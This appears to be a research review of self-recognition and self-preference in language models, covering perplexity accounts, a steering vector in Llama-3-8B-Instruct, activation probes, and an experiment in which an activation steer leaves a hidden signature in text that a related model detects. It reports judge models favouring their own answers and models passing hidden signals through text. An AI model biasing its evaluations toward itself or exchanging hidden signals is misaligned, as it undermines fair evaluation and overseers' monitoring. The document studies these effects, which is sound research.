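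To find out why some judge models favor their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer, given the user's question, under each of the six judges whose probabilities they could obtain. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Two versions of Vicuna, Koala and a Pythia-based assistant favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, but Dolly and StableLM did not. For the four judges with this preference, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. Every judge assigned lower perplexity on average to its own answers than to those of other models, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would produce self-preference without any recognition of authorship.

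Predictable answers might simply be better, so the judges' preferences need to be compared with human votes. This comparison doesn't fully account for quality, since a judge and a person can have different standards for reasons unrelated to perplexity. The six judges are also weak models from 2023, and GPT-4, the most biased judge, was not among them because its perplexities were unavailable. In a follow-up, newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models all favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, but the dataset had no answers by these models, so Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test whether authorship made a difference.

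Given the same text, a model can choose one answer as better and another as its own. A predictable answer tends to be fluent and on a familiar topic, and a judge may score it higher for this regardless of who wrote it. To claim a text, the model has to connect some property of the text with itself. Post-training also affects the two outputs differently, since some chat models almost never claim a text but readily judge quality.

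Models tend to identify the text they prefer as their own, so if perplexity influences preference, it should also have some indirect influence on authorship answers. Some Llama 3 models prefer predictable answers, but the authorship answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct don't follow perplexity. The two experiments used different texts and statistics, so the contrast isn't firm. If it holds up, the model has access to something that correlates with perplexity and uses it to judge quality but not authorship.

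### Later tests of the preference result

Later work on judges supports a moderate effect of perplexity, but not the claim that perplexity explains self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied how the judge model M-Prometheus-14B chooses between answers in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, which is in the expected direction and stronger than any correlation for Llama's authorship answers. But the judge preferred some languages to others even when the perplexity difference was the same.

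Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the perplexity explanation on tasks where judges check an answer against a list of requirements. For requirements that an answer had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be 1 among answers with similar perplexity. Across nine open-weight judges, among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 0.94 for following instructions, 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for code. A clear self-preference remained in code, and at most a very small one in the other two. Perplexity could still explain some of what remained, because a quarter of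 all answers is a wide range and a judge's own answers could have been the most predictable ones within it.

Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. In code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those that it didn't. Self-preference was therefore much stronger when the judge claimed the answer. But a judge might claim its own faulty program because it mistakes it for a good one. A judge that claims whatever it thinks is good would produce these numbers without recognizing its own writing.

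*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues more directly against familiarity. Its judges rated items that they or other models had selected rather than written, which removed differences in style. A judge's own selections should still be the most familiar to it, but self-preference was no longer significant once the study controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labels naming who had made a selection changed the scores of identical items, which the perplexity of the items can't explain. The argument assumes that a judge's selections have low perplexity for it, which is plausible but much less certain than for text the judge wrote.

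Self-preference may not be general across models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. Those nine would be hard to explain if preference mainly followed perplexity and models nearly always found their own text more predictable.

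### Edited text

Editing changes only a few words of a text, so it is a better way to look for local signals that total perplexity would miss. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another model, or sometimes the same one, change part of it. The first model then had to find the changed part. Across 36,000 stories and six frontier models, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a lot with the pair of models. It fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning and the end were the hardest to find.

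A model could find a changed passage by looking for the one with the highest perplexity. That would explain why early changes are hard to find, since the model has little context for its predictions there, but not why late changes are also hard to find, since by then it has nearly the whole story as context. A model could also detect a break in style without recognizing the surrounding text as its own, as an editor can in a stranger's story. Testing a third model on the same stories would show how much of the accuracy depends on having written them.

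Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made an even smaller change, replacing two words of a model's own answer with synonyms. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, first answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, and separately said which of the two it had written. In the 6,669 cases where the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, claiming an answer correlated with preferring it (*r* = 0.63). With the synonyms in place, the models recognized their own answers less often, especially the stronger models, and chose the correct answer more often.

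The edits might have made the answers worse, which would lower preference without any change in recognition. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had not written them. These judges changed their preferences much less than the judges that had written them. People who compared 500 original and edited answers also rated them equal in quality. Judges are therefore especially sensitive to small changes in their own text.

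The idea that models recognize their own text by its probability came from detectors like DetectGPT, which use how much a text's probability changes when its wording is slightly altered. If models did the same, replacing two words with synonyms could be enough to disrupt recognition. The researchers who proposed this acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it. The results fit equally well with recognition of a learned style, since an unusual synonym is both less probable and less like the model's usual vocabulary. Using synonyms that the judge finds as probable as the original words would help separate the two explanations, because if recognition still fell just as much, lower probability couldn't be the reason.

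In a second experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own words. Contrary to their expectations, the judges recognized their own answers more often than before. On either account, recognition should have become harder, because both texts now had the judge's style and were presumably predictable to it. Mahbub and Feng suggest that, with the differences in style gone, the judges picked the answer they agreed with. Agreement would be a third kind of cue, based on content. It is not entirely separate from likelihood, though, because a judge that chose option B when it answered the question will usually assign "B" a higher probability than "C" when it reads the two answers later. This difference would be concentrated in the few tokens that state or imply the choice, so it would hardly affect the perplexity of the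 whole answer.

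## The self-recognition vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Perplexity explained almost none of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers about authorship, so Ackerman and Panickssery looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They found a direction in the residual stream that can make the model claim or deny writing almost any text. This shows that the model has an internal feature for something like "I wrote this", as the representational account requires. But the feature may only represent a conclusion the model reaches by other means, which could still include likelihood.

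### Building the vector

Ackerman and Panickssery began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had judged confidently and correctly in the individual format. They showed the model each text again and asked who had written it, with two possible answers labeled A and B. The answers were "Me" and "Someone else" in one version, and "The author is myself" and "The author is somebody else" in another. The answer claiming authorship was labeled A about as often as B.

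The model was right only about 68% of the time on these prompts, so its earlier confidence must have depended partly on how the question was asked. It judged both texts correctly in 290 pairs, and only these were used to compute the vector. Random guessing would have produced about 184 such pairs, so the model probably got some of the 290 correct by chance.

For each layer, and for each of the last ten tokens of the prompt, Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the residual stream *h* and averaged the difference between the two texts of a pair:

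*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*(own textᵢ) − *h*(human textᵢ)), with *n* = 290.

The articles' topics vary from pair to pair, so their effects tend to cancel out in the average, leaving whatever consistently separates the two kinds of trial. The most useful vectors came from the last position before the model's answer, which Ackerman and Panickssery call the output token.

The average could also pick up features of the answer that have nothing to do with authorship, such as a preference for the letter A or the word "I". To reduce this, they ran simple prompts that told the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words like "I" and "My" or "He" and "Someone". The differences in activation between these prompts gave a "nuisance" direction *u* for each layer, with length one, which they removed from the average:

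*v* = *d* − (*d*·*u*)*u*.

They then rescaled *v* to length one. The result is the self-recognition vector.

Removing a single direction can't fully remove several unwanted features. Suppose the preferences for "A" and for "I" are two perpendicular directions, and *u* lies halfway between them. A vector that pointed purely towards "A" would still keep 71% of its length after *u* was removed. Some preference for "A" did survive in practice. Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. It normally answered B, but it answered A when they steered it with the vector.

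### Steering, projection and coloring

Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model by adding α*v* to the residual stream while it answered. With α between 3 and 6 at layers 14 to 16, the model claimed to have written every text, and with the sign reversed it denied writing any of them. The vector also worked on answers to Quora questions, which had not been used to build it. Steering at early layers did little or garbled the output, and the effect faded quickly after layer 16. Too large a multiplier was also less effective. At α = 10 and layer 16, the model claimed about 80% of the texts it had not written, compared with about 35% without steering.

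Steering shows that a vector can change an answer, but not that the model normally uses that vector. To test whether it does, Ackerman and Panickssery projected the vector out at the output token. At layer 16, this reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, with similar results in three datasets. The model therefore depends on the vector for many, but not all, of these claims.

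Neither result shows that the vector helps the model tell its own texts from others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Cognitive Surgery* that steering changes the model's claims regardless of who wrote the text, so it doesn't improve recognition. The projection result has the same limitation, because claims also fell regardless of who wrote the text. Suppose the activation had the same positive component along *v* after every text, and the model recognized its writing by some other feature. Setting that component to zero would still make the model claim fewer texts. A better test would replace the component with its average over both kinds of text, which would remove any information it carries about authorship without pushing the model towards "no". If accuracy then fell to chance, the vector would be carrying the information the model uses.

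As a control, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model while it answered unrelated questions, such as a yes-or-no task about people's names. Neither positive steering at layer 16 nor projecting the vector out had any effect, so the vector isn't a general direction for "yes". Strong negative steering had a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the direction runs from "self" to "not self", so its negative end overlaps with other kinds of negation.

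They also tried to change how the model perceived a text by adding the vector to the text's tokens but not to the output token, which they call "coloring" the text. In the individual format, the model became more likely to claim a text as its own when it was colored in the positive direction, and less likely when it was colored in the negative direction. In the paired format, coloring changed which of the two texts the model chose.

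The paired result is more informative because the possible answers are "1" and "2", so a bias towards "yes" or "me" could not have produced it. The vector must have marked one text as the model's own in a way that the model could use. But Ackerman and Panickssery added the layer 16 vector at every layer, including the middle and upper layers, where attention could carry it directly from the text to the output token. Coloring may therefore work more like adding a "mine" label that the model copies into its answer than like changing the text's apparent style.

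Removing the vector from the tokens of the texts had a much weaker effect. If removal did nothing, the probability of the correct answer would fall in about 50% of trials. In the individual format, it fell in 55.6% of trials for SAD and 58.1% for the Quora answers. In the paired format, it fell in 52.9% for SAD, which was not statistically significant, and 55.9% for Quora. Ackerman and Panickssery had not expected the model to depend on the vector here, since a few hundred short texts can't capture every sign of its style. That explanation is fair, but it means the vector accounts for little of what the model picks up as it reads.

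### From the text to the answer

Each layer has its own version of the vector, so Ackerman and Panickssery could measure where the model's activations matched it most closely. In the first of the two stages they describe, while the model reads a text, the match is closest at layers 4 to 6 of 32, and closer for the model's own texts than for human ones. This also happens in the base model, and when the input is only the text, with no question about authorship. The early activation therefore looks like a response to features of the text itself.

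The vector's activation at the output token peaks around layer 16. The correlation between this activation and the probability that the model claims the text as its own climbs steeply between layers 14 and 16, then levels off. The climb does not occur in the base model, or in the chat model without the tags that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. Projecting the vector out after layer 16 has no effect. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the layers up to that point determine whether the model claims the text, and suspect that later layers combine this result with the answer options to produce the matching letter.

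The timing is some evidence that likelihood does not cause the early activation, because at layers 4 to 6 the model has probably formed only a rough prediction to compare a token with. Word choice and phrasing are available sooner. But the decision comes about ten layers later, so surprise could still contribute to it.

The connection between the stages is also uncertain, because the vectors at layers 4 to 6 differ from the one at layer 16. The layer 16 vector matches text tokens mainly in the upper half of the model, and only diffusely. Ackerman and Panickssery did not trace a path from the early activation to the later decision. The early layers may register a difference in style that has little influence on the answer.

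The weak correlations between the layer 16 vector's activation and the model's answers support this doubt. Averaged over all layers and tokens, activation was higher for the model's own texts than for human ones by very small but statistically reliable amounts, 0.0054 in SAD and 0.0061 in the Quora answers. Ackerman and Panickssery also compared activation with the probability the model gave its answer. For the model's own texts, activation correlated with claiming authorship at 0.108 in SAD and 0.154 in Quora. For human texts, it correlated with denying authorship at −0.125 in SAD and −0.141 in Quora. All four correlations have the expected sign, but even the largest accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the answers.

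Averaging over every layer and token probably makes the relation look weaker than it is, since most of them are irrelevant to the decision. Ackerman and Panickssery propose monitoring the vector as a warning that a model is distinguishing its own words from a human's. But on these figures, the activation over a text would be a poor guide to what the model will answer, let alone to who wrote the text.

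### What the vector represents

The way Ackerman and Panickssery selected the 290 pairs makes the vector hard to interpret. In every pair, the model had written one text and said so, and a human had written the other and the model had said that too. Authorship and verdict therefore matched perfectly. Any consistent difference between the activations could come from who wrote the text, from what the model was about to answer, or from both:

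*d* = effect of authorship + effect of the verdict.

Trials that the model got wrong could separate its verdict from actual authorship. Comparing the texts it wrote and labeled as its own with those it wrote but labeled as someone else's would isolate the verdict. To isolate authorship, the comparison would be among texts it labeled as its own, between those it wrote and those it didn't. The data should already exist, because an error rate of 32% over 1,468 prompts gives about 470 wrong answers.

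The available evidence suggests that much of the vector represents the model's verdict on who wrote the text. The vector comes from the position just before the answer, where the model must have its verdict ready, and it is most effective at the layers where the correlation with the answer rises. Ackerman and Panickssery also decoded it with the Tuned Lens, a tool that translates activations from intermediate layers into the tokens they favor. The positive direction gave words such as "my", "I" and "match", and the negative direction gave "their", "different" and "other". These words answer the question of who wrote the text rather than describe its style.

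Ackerman and Panickssery compared the vectors from the separate datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors from the three summary datasets had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.49 to 0.51 with the vector from the SAD continuations. The vectors must therefore contain something that depends on the kind of text, because similarity should have been high throughout if they represented only a general verdict on whether the model wrote it. But much of what they share is probably that verdict, since all the datasets used the same question and answer options, and the average of the summary and continuation vectors decodes to words about self and other.

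The texts that activate the vector most are friendly and encouraging. One reassures a person who has lost control over their life, another urges people to get vaccinated, and a third is a playful conversation about shopping at Chanel. The texts at the negative end include forum posts that tell other people to stop replying and a technical overview of research on distributed computing. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that post-training teaches a model to produce the first kind of text and avoid the second.

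A text about the self doesn't activate the vector merely because of its topic, since one of the texts at the negative end is about the self-reference effect, a psychological phenomenon. First-person words aren't enough either, since another text at that end is a post about lighting a plaque whose author repeatedly writes "I". Tone and style seem to matter more.

This fits a feature for assistant-like prose at least as well as a feature for the model's own writing, and it is consistent with the model's difficulty distinguishing its texts from those of other chat models. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports a similar result in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which labeled its base model's summaries as its own about as confidently as the summaries it had written. A model would behave this way if it detected text it could have written rather than text it did write.

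Other work suggests that models represent the assistant character in a simple form. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona of language models to a linear direction in their activations. The self-recognition vector might overlap heavily with that direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction from the average difference between activations in assistant and roleplay settings, but uses it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true direction for the assistant. The self-recognition vector calls for the same caution, because an average difference always yields a direction, whether or not the model has a single feature that corresponds to it.

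Likelihood could also contribute to the vector. Friendly advice is probably more predictable to a chat model than angry forum posts or dense jargon, so the most activating texts would fit this explanation too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the model's answers followed perplexity, but reported no such test for the vector's activation. The near-zero correlation between answers and perplexity only loosely limits how strongly activation could correlate with perplexity. If activation at the output token had a correlation of 0.9 with the answers, and the answers had none with perplexity, the correlation between activation and perplexity could still be as high as √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Measuring that correlation directly would be easy in an open-weight model.

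### Open-ended answers

Ackerman and Panickssery's best argument that the vector is about the self comes from steering the model in free conversation. Without steering, the model attributed a newspaper passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with positive steering it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" When shown a typical chatbot reply in which the speaker denied having said something about TikTok, the unsteered model thought it very likely that it would say such a thing. With negative steering, it attributed the reply to someone else and gave reasons.

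When asked the second question again with the vector projected out, the model answered that the text was definitely not its own, but described it as a response from "a large language model like myself". It could still recognize the kind of author, but no longer claimed to be that author. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the vector detects style, and is what one would expect if the vector mostly represents the model's judgment of whether it wrote the text.

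Steering also changed what the model said about its own identity. Positive steering made it say that it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. Negative steering made it deny being LLaMA. A feature for assistant-like prose wouldn't obviously do this, so the vector must have some connection with "self" in a broader sense. But the model still answered both questions correctly with the vector projected out, so it does not seem to need the vector to identify itself correctly.

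Some examples suggest that the vector pulls the model towards the first person rather than towards a concept of itself as an AI system. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked for an example of an AI assistant, the unsteered model named Alexa. With positive steering, it invented one called Samantha, designed to "assist me (a human)". They count this as a case of the model bringing itself into its answer, but a stronger sense of being an AI assistant should not have made it call itself human. Very strong positive steering made it repeat "I am good" over and over, while strong negative steering produced nonsense with many uses of "it". Negative steering also made it give Maine's abbreviation as "Mn" instead of "Me".

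A preference for particular words or letters can't explain all of the vector's effects, though. Positive steering never made the model choose "I" as the Roman numeral for five. When option A was "I am not the author" and option B was "The author is myself", the steered model chose B, even though the vector makes the letter A more likely. Steering also changed the model's answer from "Someone else's" to "Mine" when the options had no letters.

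A test of whether the vector represents agreeableness rather than authorship was less convincing. Ackerman and Panickssery told the model that someone else had written a text and asked whether it agreed. With positive steering, the model answered "No", as expected if the vector represents authorship. But "No" was option A, and when they made "Yes" option A, steering could not change the answer. They attribute this to a bias the model already had.

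These are individual examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery don't report how often each effect occurred. Together, they make it likely that the vector includes a general sense of "me" or "mine", which the model uses when it answers questions about authorship. They don't show that the model's own texts naturally activate this sense because the model wrote them.

### Evidence from other models

Ackerman and Panickssery expect their findings about self-recognition to hold for larger models and other model families. Their evidence for this is mainly behavioral, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognizing its own Dolly texts better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. It is less certain that the findings about claims of authorship will generalize, because Bai and colleagues found that most of the models they tested rarely claimed to have written any text. Those models might have a feature that controls such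 claims but is almost never active.

No one seems to have closely replicated the vector in another model family. Ardoin and colleagues found that linear classifiers can separate a model's own text from other text using the model's activations, without relying on perplexity, but this doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it answers. Two studies of related Llama models come closer to showing this, because they change the activations and observe the effect.

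*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same averaging method to self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model compared two summaries of a news article, its own and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the one it preferred. Three other models judged by majority vote which was better. The vector was the average activation in trials where the model made an unbiased choice minus the average in trials where it wrongly preferred its own summary. When the prompt did not say who wrote the summaries, steering with this vector reversed 97% of the wrong choices. It also reversed 87% of the choices in which the model had preferred its own summary and the judges agreed, but only 23% of those in which the model and the judges had both preferred GPT-3.5's.

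Barzdukas and colleagues take this instability as a sign that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is that the vector pushes the model towards the other summary, whether or not that summary is better. They also selected trials by the model's own answers, so their vector could encode the choice, just as the self-recognition vector could encode the verdict. Layers 14 to 16 worked best in their experiments too, possibly because models of this size make many kinds of choice at these layers, not just choices about the self.

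*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* comes closest to a replication, though it uses a different kind of vector. Asvin G. sorted the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of an upcoming prediction and took the main direction along which they varied. The direction was thus based on the model's uncertainty, without labels for who had written a text or what the model had answered. Asvin G. then added it at layers 0 to 28 of 80 while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by humans. Without steering, the model assigned an average probability of 85% to having written its own summaries and 16% to having written the human ones. Strong steering towards low entropy raised both averages to about 99%, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 5%.

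An entropy direction can thus control claims of authorship almost as completely as the self-recognition vector does. This weakens the argument that a vector must represent authorship if it can make a model claim any text as its own. It also makes it more plausible that information about predictability contributes to judgments of authorship, at least in the larger model.

The two vectors behave differently, however. Coloring a text with the self-recognition vector moved the smaller model's verdict in either direction. When Asvin G. steered only the summary's tokens with the entropy vector, the model's probability of claiming its own summaries fell to about 6% in both directions, and it never claimed the human ones. Steering only the tokens before the summary worked much better, raising the probability for human summaries from 16% to 71%. The entropy vector seems to act mainly through the context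 in which the model reads a text, while the self-recognition vector can act through the text itself. The models also differ in size and version, so the contrast might not hold within a single model. Researchers could test this by building both vectors in the same model and projecting one out while steering with the other. If steering towards low entropy no longer produced claims of authorship with the self-recognition vector projected out, the entropy signal would have to act through the verdict that the vector represents.

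## What probes read from activations that the model does not report

Ackerman and Panickssery built the self-recognition vector from trials in which Llama had judged authorship correctly, so the vector could reflect the model's answer as much as the text's author. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a probe to predict who wrote each text, regardless of the model's answer. Such probes separate a model's own text from human text far better than the model does when asked. But they may be detecting machine text in general, and their success doesn't show that the model uses what they detect.

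### A probe on one-sentence summaries

Ardoin and colleagues tested three Llama models and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Each model summarized 8,192 short BBC articles in one or two sentences, and the researchers used a probe to distinguish these summaries from the BBC's own. To make the model summaries as similar as possible to the human ones, they prompted the models to use a neutral, journalistic tone and avoid bullet points, quotes and introductory phrases. The human summaries averaged 26 tokens, the Llama models' 27 to 31, and Ministral's 44.

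To represent a summary of *n* tokens as a single vector, Ardoin and colleagues ran the model over it and averaged the activations *h*ᵢ at one layer:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ.

They then trained a linear discriminant classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. This classifier gives each text the score *w*·*r* + *b*, where

*w* = *C*⁻¹(*μ*(own) − *μ*(human)).

The difference between the two averages *μ* is the kind of quantity Ackerman and Panickssery used for their vector. Multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix *C* gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group.

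The table gives AUROC scores in percent, so 50 is guessing. For perplexity, the more predictable text ranks higher.

| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, without prompt | Perplexity, without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.99 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

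With the prompt, the two methods work almost equally well, so these results don't favor either account. Without it, perplexity is useless for the Llama models, because much of a summary's predictability comes from the article and the request. For Ministral, the human summary is more predictable than the model's own about 68% of the time. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have seen some of these BBC texts in training.

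The near-perfect perplexity scores with the prompt contrast with the earlier test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose own summary had the lower perplexity in only 54% of pairs from XSum, another BBC dataset. That is close to the table's scores without the prompt, so the difference may come from the context in which each team calculated perplexity. Sampling may also have contributed, because Ardoin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes a model's text more predictable to it. Either way, a model's predictions can identify its own summaries almost perfectly in the right context, but a recognition test may not provide that context.

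The results without the prompt show that the activations contain information about a text's source that its overall perplexity does not, but they don't rule out surprise as part of that information. Suppose a model's own summaries all had a perplexity near 20, while half the human summaries had 10 and half had 40. Perplexity would then get an AUROC of 50, even though a rule that accepted only values near 20 would make no mistakes. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learned what human summaries look like from about 13,000 labeled texts, while the perplexity baseline is a single number with no training.

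### Whether the probe detects the model itself

A probe trained to distinguish one model's summaries from the BBC's could learn any difference between them. It might detect the model's own writing, machine writing in general, or the BBC's house style.

The results for other models' texts suggest that the Llama probes mostly detect machine writing. Ardoin and colleagues kept the reading model and its probe fixed but replaced the model's summaries with another model's. A probe that detected only the model's own writing should have rejected these replacements. But the Llama-3.1-8B probe was 98.0% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B's own summaries and 98.7% with Ministral's, and the probes for the two smaller Llama models also did slightly better with Ministral's summaries.

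Ministral's probe was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' summaries. If half of the test texts were human and the probe classified nearly all of them correctly, it must have classified between 54% and 62% of the Llama summaries as machine text. It therefore detected something that Ministral's summaries have and many Llama summaries lack, though this could simply be Ministral's extra length.

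Ardoin and colleagues did control for length in another test with Llama-3.1-8B. They put every summary in lowercase, removed the punctuation, and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 22 characters. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The probe also worked across topics. For example, one trained on technology news scored 99.5 on entertainment news. These results make it unlikely that the probe relied on formatting, length or subject matter. It could still have relied on house style, because all the human texts came from the BBC, or on word choice, which the controls barely changed.

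The probe's success at the lowest layer makes word choice a likely explanation. For the Llama models without the prompt, the worst layer was layer 0, but its AUROC was only 1.4 to 1.8 points below that of the best layer, which puts it at about 97. Before a transformer's first attention step, the activation at each position depends only on the token there. Averaging these activations gives

*r* = Σ *f*(*v*) *E*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v*,

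where *f*(*v*) is the share of the text made up of token *v*, and *E*(*v*) is the fixed vector that the model looks up for that token. The probe's score is then Σ *f*(*v*) (*w*·*E*(*v*)) + *b*, so every token has a fixed weight and word order makes no difference. If BBC editors tend to write "a man" where the models give his name, for example, a probe could learn this from token frequencies alone.

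If layer 0 instead means the output of the first transformer block, one round of attention has already mixed in some context. But the model has barely begun to predict the next token, so it is unlikely to have a prediction to compare with the text, and even less likely to have a representation of the author. Higher layers remove between half and two thirds of the ranking errors that remain at layer 0. This improvement could come from phrasing, grammar, surprise or a representation of the author.

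Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a text-only baseline, which would show how much the activations contribute. A simple classifier that counts words might also score 97. Another useful control would be to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, since averages of random token vectors also preserve a lot of information about word frequencies.

Neither control would show whether a model has special access to its own writing. To test that, researchers would need to run several models on the same texts. Llama would have an advantage in recognizing its own summaries if its activations separated them from Ministral's better than a third model's activations did. Otherwise, any model that represents style well could separate them equally well.

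### A signature that researchers put in

Ardoin and colleagues then tested whether they could add a recognizable signal of their own. They drew a random vector *v* with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, leaving about 12 of 4,096 entries nonzero in Llama-3.1-8B. As the model wrote, they added 5*v* to its middle-layer activations at every token. When an unmodified copy of the model later read the text, its activations at the same layer tended to point slightly towards *v*.

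The unsteered reader receives only the steered writer's words, so the vector must have changed which words the writer chose. Reading those words must then have partly recreated the vector. Ardoin and colleagues found no obvious difference in the texts, and their quality measures changed little for the Llama models.

When the writer had used one of two random vectors, picking the one closer to the reader's activations was correct for 84.6% of texts. A small neural network trained on the activations reached 99.1%. These texts were up to 512 tokens long, much longer than the news summaries. After another model had heavily paraphrased them, the two methods still scored 77.8% and 89.3%. The first few tokens were almost useless, and accuracy grew as the text went on.

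The signature carried over between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly at all between Llama and Ministral. A classifier trained on one Llama version got F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.94 on texts by the other. On texts by a steered Ministral, it scored between 0.51 and 0.65, where guessing would give about 0.5. Ardoin and colleagues compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up hidden traits from another model's text only if the two share a base model.

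A simpler reason to expect this failure is that entry 1,700 of Llama's activations has no particular connection with entry 1,700 of Ministral's, so adding the same list of numbers to both models should affect their writing differently. The two Llama versions share most of their internal layout because one was trained from the other. These tests also don't show whether Ministral could learn to read Llama's signatures, because Ardoin and colleagues always used Llama as the reader.

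The signature comes from a randomly chosen steering vector, so it is not a natural sign of self-authorship. The classifier can tell apart two copies of one model steered with different vectors, even though both are equally "self". The researchers also did not ask the model whether it had written anything. But the experiment shows how a natural sign could work. If a model had an internal state that was active only while it wrote as itself, that state could influence its word choice, and reading the text could partly reactivate it. The experiment does not establish whether an unsteered model has such a state, or whether the state is strong enough to leave a trace in a short text.

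### Separable activations and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues compared what a classifier can find in a model's activations with what the model reports when asked. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. People, ChatGPT and the three models wrote answers to questions about finance, medicine, law, psychology and general topics. Each model then judged these answers in the individual format.

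The classifier uses the final layer's activation *h* at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In the first version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected these activations for a model's own texts and for another author's. They then used singular value decomposition to find the 64 directions that account for most of the activations in each group. These directions form the columns of a matrix *V*(own) for the model's texts and *V*(other) for the other author's. For a new text, the classifier computes

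*E*(own) = ‖*V*(own)ᵀ*h*‖ and *E*(other) = ‖*V*(other)ᵀ*h*‖,

which measure how much of *h* lies in each set of directions, and it chooses the author with the larger value.

For example, suppose activations have only three dimensions. The model's own texts vary along the first and second, and another author's along the first and third. A new text with *h* = (10, 2, 1) has *E*(own) = √104 ≈ 10.20 and *E*(other) = √101 ≈ 10.05, so the classifier attributes it to the model. Most of *h* lies along the first dimension, which both groups share, and the decision depends on the small remainder. Real activations also differ little between groups. In Qwen, the features of its own texts had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to those of human texts and 0.98 to those of the other models' texts.

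The next table gives the accuracy for each opponent. The number in brackets is the accuracy of the model's own printed answers.

| Model | Against human text | Against ChatGPT | Against Qwen | Against Llama | Against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5% (46.2%) | 94.3% (32.9%) | – | 65.7% (31.9%) | 73.5% (46.7%) |
| Llama | 67.3% (45.0%) | 76.1% (50.0%) | 63.5% (49.7%) | – | 60.0% (50.0%) |
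| DeepSeek | 98.3% (63.6%) | 95.0% (38.2%) | 86.3% (45.4%) | 72.5% (48.0%) | – |

Zhou and colleagues present the higher numbers as an improvement in the models' own self-recognition. After the classifier chose an author, they pushed the activation strongly towards the output token for that answer. Accuracy hardly changed above a certain strength of push, which suggests that the model was just printing the classifier's choice. The same push would make a model print the choice of any classifier, including one that used only the text. The higher numbers therefore measure how separable the activations are, while the numbers in brackets measure what the models could report.

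A classifier reading Qwen's activations separates Qwen's answers from human ones almost perfectly, but Qwen's replies when asked are no better than guessing. The classifier is much less accurate against Llama, at 65.7%, which would fit if the activations mainly distinguish recent chat models' text from human or older ChatGPT text. The DeepSeek model's classifier is 86.3% accurate against Qwen, its close relative, so activations can also separate two similar models, although DeepSeek's additional training may have given it an easily recognizable style.

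A probe by Ardoin and colleagues separated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from human ones almost perfectly. This casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' view that Llama's low scores are a sign of little native ability to recognize itself. Ardoin and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text, and they used a different kind of classifier and different texts from Zhou and colleagues. A weak result can mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place, so a probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the information available.

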